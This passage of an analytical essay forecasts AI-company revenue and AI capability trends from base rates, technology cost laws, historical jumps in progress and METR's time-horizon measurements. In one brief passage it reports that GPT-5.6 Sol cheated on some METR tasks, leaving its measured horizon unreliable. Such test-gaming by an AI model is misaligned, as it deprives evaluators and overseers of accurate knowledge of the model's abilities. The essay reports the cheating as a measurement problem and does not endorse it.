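| Distinct companies | 2,229 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 2,230 |

Counting companies raises the estimate more than eightfold, which is probably slightly too much, because 8.5 consecutive records span about twelve years, enough for two or three separate five-year periods. The best count is somewhere between the two rows, and it is reduced by companies going through the same booms and recessions.

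Neither rule uses the size of the gap between 108% and the fastest growth on record. A forecaster can include it by extending the tail of the distribution of past growth. Suppose one company in a thousand multiplies its sales by nine in five years, which is about 55% a year, and the share of companies falls with the square of the multiple. OpenAI's forecast requires a multiple of 39, which about one company in 19,000 would achieve. If the share fell with the cube, it would be one in 84,000, and if it fell in simple proportion, one in 4,400. No company on record has grown that fast, so the data can't show which assumption is right.

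All these figures treat OpenAI as a company picked at random, but it attracted attention because it was growing faster than the others. If past and future companies come from the same distribution, each of the 2,229 past companies and the roughly 300 that will enter the size range in a decade is equally likely to be the fastest. The chance that one of the newcomers will set the record is 300 ÷ 2,529, or 12%. A forecaster who knows that OpenAI leads its generation should therefore start nearer to 12% than to one in 2,230. But a new record could be far below 108% a year, so the probability of the forecast itself should be lower than 12%.

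### What OpenAI and Anthropic have earned since

OpenAI also projected revenue of $200 billion for 2030, so Mauboussin and Callahan repeated the analysis starting from its 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. Reaching the projection would require growth of 72.7% a year. They found no company that had grown that fast among almost 3,700 records with starting revenue of $10 billion to $15 billion, or among more than 16,400 with starting revenue of $6.5 billion or more. The odd cutoff of $6.5 billion suggests that some slightly smaller company did.

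A forecaster who ignored these records and extended OpenAI's own trend did well for a while. Epoch AI's *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) fitted a growth rate of 3.2× a year (90% interval 3.0× to 3.4×) to OpenAI's run rate, which is recent sales projected to a full year, between the end of 2023 and August 2025. From $13 billion in August 2025, that trend gives $42 billion in August 2026 and about $50 billion at the end of September 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put the actual run rate at just over $40 billion in August and almost exactly on the trend in September.

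Growth then stopped for two months. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, some 20% below what the company had expected. If the trend had held, it would have been $61 billion, or $56 billion at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. The forecasting firm FutureSearch had expected at least $63 billion by the end of the year. The two flat months may be noise. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports 50% growth between the second and third quarters, and growth over the five months to November was still around 2.6× a year.

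The table combines figures from You and Bye with later figures for each company. Some of OpenAI's figures are the combined total minus Anthropic's figure.

| Run rate, $ billions | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 5.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Start of 2026 | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| August 2026 | over 40 | 65 | 105 |
| End of September 2026 | 50 | 71 | 121 |
| End of October 2026 | 50 | 81 | 131 |

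You and Bye combine the two companies because Anthropic was partly taking the lead from OpenAI, and a company can grow very fast for a while by winning its rival's customers. The combined run rate grew 3.1× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025, and at an annualized 7.5× in the first seven months of 2026. From August to October it grew by a quarter, or about 2.4× a year. That was much slower, but still faster than any large company in the older records had sustained.

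Anthropic's accounts are more reliable because the company filed them for its stock market listing. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The second quarter of 2026 brought in $11.6 billion, so the first must have brought in about $4.7 billion, slightly more than the $4.6 billion in revenue for all of 2025.

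That 2025 figure puts Anthropic in the same size class as OpenAI in 2024. Even if Anthropic earned a flat $81 billion a year through 2030, its growth over the five years would average 77% a year. Mauboussin and Callahan found no company starting at $5.6 billion or more that had managed 75%. Because one extraordinary year can secure a five-year record, a forecaster should update quickly after such a year.

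Quarterly revenue can hide a slowdown. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, but much of that came from growth in the spring, which lifted all of the third quarter. Its run rate rose 25% in the three months to the end of October, with growth of about 9% in August and September together and then, by Ehsan's calculation, 14% in October alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. October is consistent with that, but one month of a measure based on 28 days of usage is weak evidence.

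### What OpenAI still needs

The growth OpenAI needs to reach $145 billion depends on which 2026 figure a forecaster starts from, and the published figures differ by a factor of two. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains one source of the difference. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and counts the provider's cut as an expense (gross recording). OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales (net recording). US accounting rules allow both methods. News outlets had reported a run rate of $70 billion for OpenAI in September, but that was the company's attempt to restate its sales by Anthropic's method. By its own method, the figure was $50 billion.

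A run rate also differs from revenue earned over a year. OpenAI expected about $35 billion of actual revenue for 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

| Starting figure for 2026 | Growth needed each year to reach $145 billion in 2029 |
|---|---|
| $35 billion: revenue expected for the year | 61% |
| $50 billion: run rate, OpenAI's method | 43% |
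| $70 billion: run rate, Anthropic's method | 27% |

Only the top row compares figures measured the same way, because the 2029 projection is for full-year revenue under OpenAI's own accounting. Restated figures are also uncertain, since investors who tried to convert the two companies' numbers concluded that they lacked the information to do it accurately. Taken at face value, the conversion puts OpenAI and Anthropic almost level at the end of September, at $70 billion and $71 billion, rather than at $50 billion and $71 billion.

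OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue of $35 billion is well above the $16 billion that steady growth of 108% a year from 2024 would have produced. It is also above the roughly $30 billion implied by the company's own 2025 projection. OpenAI now needs to grow 61% a year, much less than the original 108%, but it has to do so from a much larger base.

Another way to judge the target is by how quickly growth may fade. Revenue grew by about 250% in 2025 and, if the company's estimate is right, by about 170% in 2026, so the 2026 growth rate would be about two-thirds of the 2025 rate. The table projects revenue from $35 billion if each year's growth rate is a fixed fraction of the previous year's.

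| Share of the growth rate kept each year | Revenue in 2027 | Revenue in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | $74 billion | $196 billion |
| 58% | $69 billion | $145 billion |
| Half | $65 billion | $111 billion |
| A quarter | $50 billion | $57 billion |

OpenAI's growth can therefore fade only somewhat faster than it did last year. The bottom row is close to what would happen if the autumn plateau lasted through 2027. The difference in revenue between keeping two-thirds and keeping half would be hard to see in a single year, at about $9 billion, but it amounts to $85 billion by 2029.

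There are also precedents for the growth OpenAI still needs, which is a 4.1-fold increase in revenue in three years. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's revenue grew slightly more than 2× a year for two years from a base of about $28 billion, so Nvidia achieved about the same growth in less time, from a slightly smaller base. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, increased its revenue from $10 billion to $100 billion between 2019 and 2024, or 58% a year. ByteDance is missing from Mauboussin and Callahan's sample of US public companies because it is private and Chinese. OpenAI was also private, so that sample is an imperfect reference class for it.

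These precedents are few, and the list may be incomplete because Epoch AI compiled it largely by querying AI models and spot-checking the answers. They still allow a rough estimate that accounts for OpenAI's growth. Three US companies on the list more than doubled their revenue in a year from above $10 billion. Nvidia did so again the next year, while Gilead Sciences and Cheniere Energy levelled off. Laplace's rule gives a (1 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 40%, chance that another such company would more than double its revenue again. A stricter class is the four companies that went from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in three years. Only Google reached $100 billion, and it took ten years. The rule gives a 1/(4 + 2), or 17%, chance that another such company would reach $100 billion in time to match OpenAI's forecast.

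A chance between one in six and two in five therefore seems defensible. That is thousands of times higher than the one in 18,900 from the full sample, and the increase comes from OpenAI's revenue since 2024. These narrower classes already take that growth into account, so it doesn't justify going higher still. But the flat autumn is new information, and it supports the lower half of the range.

### A new kind of company, or a late slowdown?

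You and Bye offer two readings of the figures. In the first, AI is "defying gravity". Other technology companies saturate their markets, but AI companies keep finding new ones because each improvement in the models makes new kinds of work possible. Each year of undiminished growth is then evidence that AI companies belong in their own reference class. In the second, 2026 was one last growth spurt, which happened because coding agents (AI programs that write software with little supervision) became good enough to sell widely around the end of 2025.

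OpenAI has had a similar growth spurt before. Its revenue was reportedly $28 million in 2022, and its annual run rate was $2 billion by the end of 2023, about a year after ChatGPT launched. Epoch AI's statistical fit puts growth at 13.8× a year in 2023, dropping abruptly to 3.2× at the end of that year. People who expected a slowdown then were right, but OpenAI still grew faster than almost any other company for nearly three more years. Its growth could also slow after 2026 and remain unusually fast.

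The two readings differ over where the new revenue comes from. Growth from diffusion, as more customers adopt what already exists, must slow as the remaining customers run out, while growth from better models can continue as long as the models improve. Anthropic's accounts offer some evidence of diffusion. According to Ehsan, the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026, a factor of about 12.5. Revenue also rose about twelvefold, so the growth seems to have come mainly from more large customers and much less from larger bills. At OpenAI, insiders blamed the flat autumn on customers who had not raised their spending. But the two sources of growth are hard to separate, since better models also attract new customers.

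Growth at the pace of 2024 and 2025 can't last for long. You and Bye calculate that if the leading AI companies' revenue kept tripling each year, it would match the size of the world economy in about six years, though they don't offer this as a forecast. Before then, either growth slows or AI transforms the economy, and each further year of tripling makes the second outcome more plausible.

The industry can keep growing while OpenAI misses its target. In October 2026 Anthropic added $10 billion to its run rate while OpenAI's stayed flat, partly because some early testers disliked OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. Forlini also reports that Google's latest model was gaining market share. OpenAI replies that its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising is growing quickly. Competition also lowers prices. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced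 Anthropic's third-quarter growth by about $600 million, or about 3.5% of that quarter's revenue. Base rates for single companies already include losses to rivals, which an industry-wide trend line leaves out.

A fast-growing company also has to pay for its growth. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, compared with the $17 billion Mauboussin and Callahan cited in February, and a person familiar with its finances put its reserves at $130 billion. At that rate the money would last just under three years, to about the end of 2029. The company was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Its growth also depends on new data centers, and large building projects have a poor record. In a database of 16,000 projects that Mauboussin and Callahan cite, 8.5% finished on time and on budget. They note that the modular designs AI companies now favor tend to do better.

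The forecasts of AI companies are also not independent of each other. Oracle projected that its cloud business would grow from $10 billion in fiscal 2025 to $166 billion in fiscal 2030, or 75% a year, based largely on signed contracts. Contracts are better evidence than a trend, but their value depends on whether the customers can pay. Oracle and OpenAI are partners in Stargate, a venture that plans to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure, so a shortfall at OpenAI could undermine both companies' forecasts. A forecaster should not count the two as separate evidence that growth at this pace has become normal.

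Investors have bet heavily on the more optimistic reading. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion. If Anthropic earns about $50 billion in 2026, its revenue would have to grow 62% to 73% a year for four more years, from a larger base than OpenAI's. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November.

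OpenAI's forecast can't be checked until the company reports its 2029 revenue, and an accounting change could distort the result. If OpenAI switched to Anthropic's method, and partner sales still added 40% to its total, revenue of $104 billion by its current method would appear as $145 billion. Forecasters should therefore state which method they assume. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, after which it will have to publish audited accounts. To reach $145 billion with steadily fading growth, it needs about $69 billion of revenue in 2027, which would mean its run rate rising from $50 billion to about $93 billion by the end of that year. Revenue closer to $50 billion would mean that the plateau had lasted, and OpenAI would have to almost triple it in the remaining two years.

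## How regular are technology trends, and how often do they break?

A company can stop growing because a rival takes its customers, even while the technology they both sell keeps improving. Researchers have therefore studied the cost and performance of technologies separately from company growth. Their findings support trend extrapolation much more strongly than company records do, although some technology trends have jumped and others have stopped.

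### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for a more general pattern, in which the cost of one unit of a technology falls by about the same percentage every year:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−r × t)

Here r is the yearly rate of decline. An older rule comes from Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of airplanes in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost depends on cumulative production, the total number of units ever made:

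cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−w)

If w is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%. The usual explanation is that producers learn by making things. A subsidy that raises production should therefore make the cost fall faster under Wright's law, but make no difference under Moore's law.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared these two laws and four others on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and beer. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each law to the data up to a past date and comparing its forecast with the costs that followed. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula combining Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. The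 choice of law mattered little, since errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

The two laws performed almost equally well because production also tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a rate g, Wright's law implies that cost falls at a rate of w × g a year, which is Moore's law with r = w × g. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and the 62 technologies fitted the prediction closely. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested both laws and found that they usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so a forecaster can't expect to correct one law's errors by using the other.

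Rates of improvement differ widely between technologies but change little over time. According to *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018), the engineer Christopher Magee and colleagues measured rates from 3.1% to 65% a year in different fields. Computing improves faster than most technologies, but over a few decades its improvement is also roughly exponential. Over longer periods it has improved faster than exponentially, so a constant rate is only an approximation.

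### A forecast with an error band

A trend line alone doesn't tell a forecaster how wrong it might be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, supply an error band by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + noise

The drift is the average yearly change, which is negative for an improving technology. In a random walk, each year starts from where the last one ended, so a surprise has a lasting effect on the level. Nagy and colleagues had assumed that costs return to a fixed trend line. Their solar forecast therefore began with a sudden drop, because prices had recently been above the line. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially for short forecasts.

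The variance of the forecast error, in its simplest form, is:

K² × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

The variance of the forecast error is K²(τ + τ²/m), where K is the standard deviation of the yearly noise, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term comes from future yearly noise, which accumulates. The second comes from estimating the drift from a limited record, and it equals the first when τ = m. For a ten-year forecast, the variance is (10 + 20)K² = 30K² with a record of 5 changes and (10 + 5)K² = 15K² with a record of 20. A short record also gives a poor estimate of K, which adds to the uncertainty.

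To test the model, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had not improved by a statistically significant amount. For the other 53, they made more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only six years of data. Errors grew with the horizon about as fast as the model predicted, but the average squared error was roughly twice what the simple formula implies. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, which makes deviations from the trend add up faster. When they added one number for this, shared by all technologies, the model matched both the size and the spread of the errors. They chose that number to fit the errors, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Longer records gave better forecasts, which suggests that the underlying rates were fairly stable.

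The test makes trend extrapolation look more accurate than it is. First, Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide which ones were improving, and a forecaster at the time would not have had that record. They removed 13 technologies, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13% a year. Second, the data set contains only technologies with readily available records, and a technology that its makers abandoned early is unlikely to have left a long record. The test therefore supports extending an existing trend, but it provides little evidence about whether a new technology will begin to improve.

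Solar panels give a worked example. In 2013 solar modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Their price record had 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. For 2030, which is 17 years ahead, the middle forecast is:

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15 per watt

The simple formula gives a variance of 0.15² × (17 + 17² ÷ 33) = 0.58. Farmer and Lafond's correction for runs of good and bad years raises it to 1.07, for a standard deviation of 1.03 on the logarithmic scale. One standard deviation is therefore a factor of 2.8 in price. The same calculation gives these forecasts for other years:

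| Year | Middle forecast, $ per watt | 95% band | Chance that the price is above its 2013 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.74 | 0.55 to 1.00 | 26% |
| 2018 | 0.50 | 0.20 to 1.25 | 14% |
| 2023 | 0.30 | 0.07 to 1.26 | 8% |
| 2030 | 0.15 | 0.02 to 1.13 | 5% |

The forecast band gets much wider with time, but the chance of no progress falls because the expected price decline grows faster than the noise. A forecaster can therefore be quite sure that the price will fall while knowing little about how far. If the record had only 5 yearly changes with the same drift and noise, one standard deviation in 2030 would be a factor of 5.5 instead of 2.8, and the chance of a higher price would be about 16%.

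Solar modules also had the fastest price decline of the ten energy technologies in the data set. Part of that lead may be luck, which is a reason to shrink their rate toward the others. If the forecaster used the 7% annual decline of concentrating solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat, the middle forecast for 2030 would be $0.25. That is well inside the error band, so for a single technology the band matters more than the exact amount of shrinkage.

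### Jumps ahead of the trend

Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors include the effects of ordinary breaks in trend, but most of their records cover only a few decades. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, searched much longer records for sudden jumps to get a baseline for how likely AI is to make one. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the group gathered about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, partly by offering a bounty and by searching online for abrupt-looking graphs, then looked for data on the most promising ones. Because the group was looking for jumps, its results give an upper limit on how common they are.

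The study measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, which makes a break of 95 years. The study called a break large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

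AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends. Of these, 20 had at least one break of more than ten years and 15 had a large one. But many of the earlier trends were too short or erratic to extrapolate with confidence, and only 12 trends had a break that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all of those:

| Event | Measure | Break, in years of earlier progress |
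|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a human-made object | 227 |
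| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

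Some of these jumps came from a steady trend that crossed a threshold. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that airplanes had been getting faster since 1903 but could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean. When their range finally allowed it, they crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. A forecaster could have predicted this jump by tracking the speed and range of airplanes, but not by tracking crossing times alone. The same was true of missiles. Nuclear weapons were different because they drew on a newly discovered physical process and a sudden, enormous investment.

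The size of a break also depends on the measure. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were far more powerful per kilogram than earlier explosives, but Grace found no clear sign that they were cheaper for the same effect. The size of a break also depends on the assumed shape of the old trend. British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and if all ships followed that trend, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

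Many famous inventions caused barely any visible break in the data. AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and found none in particle accelerator energy, telecommunications capacity or US deaths from syphilis after penicillin arrived. It also found none in the study's two AI trends, the ratings of chess programs and the error rates of image-recognition programs up to 2012.

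On average, each trend had about one large, robust break per thousand years of data, so the chance of one occurring during a ten-year forecast was at most about 1%. But such breaks accounted for 14% of the progress in the trends, so forecasters who ignore them will usually be right but will underestimate long-run progress.

A jump can also signal a lasting change of pace. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to rising 5.7. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it gives forecasters a reason to expect fast progress to continue after a jump instead of returning immediately to the old rate.

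### A limit that didn't come, and one that did

AI Impacts counted jumps forward but not stalls, which forecasters have expected both too early and too late. The best-known example of expecting a stall too early is the International Energy Agency's work on solar power. The agency, which advises governments, publishes projections in its annual World Energy Outlook, and the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra has charted them against what happened. According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest installations, then projected that annual installations would stay roughly constant. Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* reports Hoekstra's finding that these projections had been wrong every year since 2002.

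Hoekstra updated the chart after the IEA's 2018 report, and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) describes the agency's projections as once again too low. The IEA's main projections assumed particular government policies, so they were not pure forecasts. But pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports that even its most progressive scenarios were far too low. The agency did make large corrections elsewhere, including a 2022 increase in its five-year forecast for all renewable power, described in Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*.

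Annual solar additions finally fell in 2026. Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the agency expected 547 gigawatts (GW) of new solar for the year, down 14% from 634 GW in 2025, and called it the first decline in more than a decade. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) dates the previous decline to 2018. The analysis company BloombergNEF expected 556 GW but had forecast 649 GW as late as August, so even a forecast made a few months ahead failed to predict the decline. The main cause was a reform in China, which had installed more than 60% of the new capacity in 2025. The reform made solar producers sell at market prices, which were much lower than the prices they had been getting.

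This does little to vindicate the earlier projections. Someone who had predicted a levelling-off every year from 2002 would have been wrong more than twenty times before being right. The agency again expects little change, with 632 GW of additions in 2030, almost the same as in 2025. The case for a plateau is better this time, because BloombergNEF sees several large markets nearing saturation and operators having to switch off solar plants for more hours to protect the grid. But in its own report, the trade association SolarPower Europe expected growth in every region outside China. It also warned against mistaking the decline for a structural slowdown, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). A policy change in one country is weaker evidence of a ceiling than a worldwide decline would be.

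The slowdown may also allow a test of Moore's law against Wright's, which Nagy and colleagues could not do because too few of their technologies had stopped growing exponentially. When they wrote, solar production was doubling about every three years. If prices were then falling by 10% a year, each doubling of cumulative production cut them by about 26%. SolarPower Europe expects the world's total solar capacity to slightly more than double by 2030, in about five years. Over those years, Wright's law implies that module prices will fall by about 6% a year, or 26% in total, while Moore's law implies that they will keep falling by 10% a year, or 39% in total.

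Airspeed records show the opposite error. AI Impacts found that the record rose by about 16 miles per hour each year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, reached a speed 19 years ahead of the trend. After that, the record rose by 129 miles per hour a year. A forecaster who trusted the link between jumps and faster progress would have been right for a while. But the Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the record as a series of three or four propulsion technologies, each of which improved until it reached its physical limit and a better one replaced it. The last, the ramjet, reached its limit at about 3,500 kilometers per hour, and nobody was willing to pay for a successor. AI Impacts' data end in 1976, and the record still stands. Even at the old rate of 16 miles per hour a year, it would have risen by 800 miles per hour since then.

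The limit also depends on the measure, because the airspeed record excludes missiles. They had already reached about 10,000 knots in 1957, more than five times the final record. The limit applied to a kind of aircraft that people had stopped paying to improve, when they had already found another way to go faster.

An engineer could have worked out roughly where ramjets would reach their limit, and an economist could have noticed that no government wanted to fund what came next. The flat line in the solar projections had no comparable reason behind it. Astral Codex Ten concludes that forecasters who expect a trend to bend should say what will cause the bend, and applies this to S-curves that researchers had fitted to AI progress.

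For a trend that nobody understands, the post recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest form, the rule gives a trend that is T years old a T ÷ (T + t) chance of lasting another t years. It gave the 33-year trend in solar module prices a 33 ÷ 50, or 66%, chance of lasting from 2013 to 2030. The rule assumes that the forecaster has come across the trend at a random point in its life, which is doubtful if the trend drew attention because of a spectacular recent run. It also gives very wide ranges. The airspeed record had been rising for 73 years by 1976, so the rule gave it an even chance of rising for another 73, but it stopped rising immediately.

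### What counts as the base rate for a trend

Nagy and colleagues, and later Farmer and Lafond, tested how well cost trends continue across many technologies, so extending a technology's cost trend is an outside-view forecast. Of the 66 technologies with usable records, 53 were improving significantly, and their past rates of improvement predicted later rates fairly well. The base rate for a technology that has improved steadily for a decade or more is therefore continued exponential improvement at about the same pace, with a wide error band.

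"Trust base rates" and "extrapolate the trend" can be the same advice. They conflict when the forecaster builds the reference class from levels instead of rates of change. For example, the world had never installed 600 GW of solar power in a year before 2025, but there are dozens of cases in which a steady rate of improvement continued.

In any given decade, a technology trend is less likely to speed up or level off lastingly than to continue at its existing pace, so a forecaster who predicts a lasting change needs stronger evidence than one who predicts continuation. Such changes are much more common over a whole century. About 39% of the trends AI Impacts studied had at least one sharp change of pace, though the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain breaks.

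This base rate comes mostly from unit costs, and it transfers poorly to installations and sales, which depend on how many buyers are left. A price can keep halving without using up its market. In solar power the two trends may already be diverging, since the International Energy Agency expects about as many installations in 2030 as in 2025, while Moore's law still implies cheaper modules every year. A forecaster who cites a technology's falling cost as evidence that its sales will keep growing exponentially is using the wrong reference class.

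## Is AI's capability trend about to bend?

The best-known trend line in AI tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calls this length the time horizon, and it has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. The base rate from other technologies suggests that such a trend will continue at about the same pace. But this trend is only seven years old, METR is running out of tasks hard enough to extend it, and researchers disagree about whether it is levelling off or speeding up.

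### How METR measures time horizon

METR states the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs to finish it. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and for most tasks it averages their successful times on a logarithmic scale. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools and work through many steps, then tries each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers then fit a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

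chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon completes 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

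Most of the estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports the last one, for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
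| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The growth rate depends on where the trend line starts. In the January 2026 data, the horizon doubled every 196 days (about 3.6-fold growth a year) if the line starts in 2019, every 131 days (interval 107 to 161, about 7-fold a year) if it starts in 2023, and every 89 days (about 17-fold a year) if it starts in 2024. If the horizon kept growing from Opus 4.5 at these rates, it would reach a month of human work, about 167 hours, in mid-2028, autumn 2027 or early 2027, respectively.

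### How far to trust the readings

METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January suite take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Through 2025, the upper bound of a model's confidence interval was usually three or four times the lower bound, but for Opus 4.6 it was twelve times. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only five tasks of that length.

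A month later the measurement broke down because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, so the original series can't show whether growth continued after the spring of 2026.

METR's doubling time is more dependable than its individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.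 The analysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time too. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131.

A deeper objection is that the time a task takes humans is an arbitrary scale for AI ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated from data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line. The estimated difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

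This could explain part of the speed-up that METR measured in 2024, when the best models were crossing that easy stretch. It can't explain the growth that followed, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past 30 minutes in February 2025. The increase from its one-hour time horizon to Opus 4.6's 12 hours a year later implies a doubling about every 97 days. Using the bottom of the Opus 4.6 interval instead gives about 144 days, still faster than the rate since 2019.

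High scores on METR's tasks also don't mean equal ability in ordinary work, because the tasks are self-contained and have success criteria a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), compares estimates on METR's scale with data OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, Naam reports, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A constant ratio would not change the growth rate. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, which is more relevant to whether the trend is bending.

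### An S-curve fitted to the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), and in a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted a logistic S-curve to the 15 leading models up to November 2025 and found that its inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, had already passed on June 6, 2025. The root-mean-square error against the observed horizons was about 5 minutes for their curve and about 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

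The two fits weight the models differently, however. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a given percentage error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimized errors in minutes, so the early models, with horizons of seconds or a few minutes, hardly affect the fit. Their result depends mostly on the eight models released from September 2024 onward, whose horizons rose roughly linearly.

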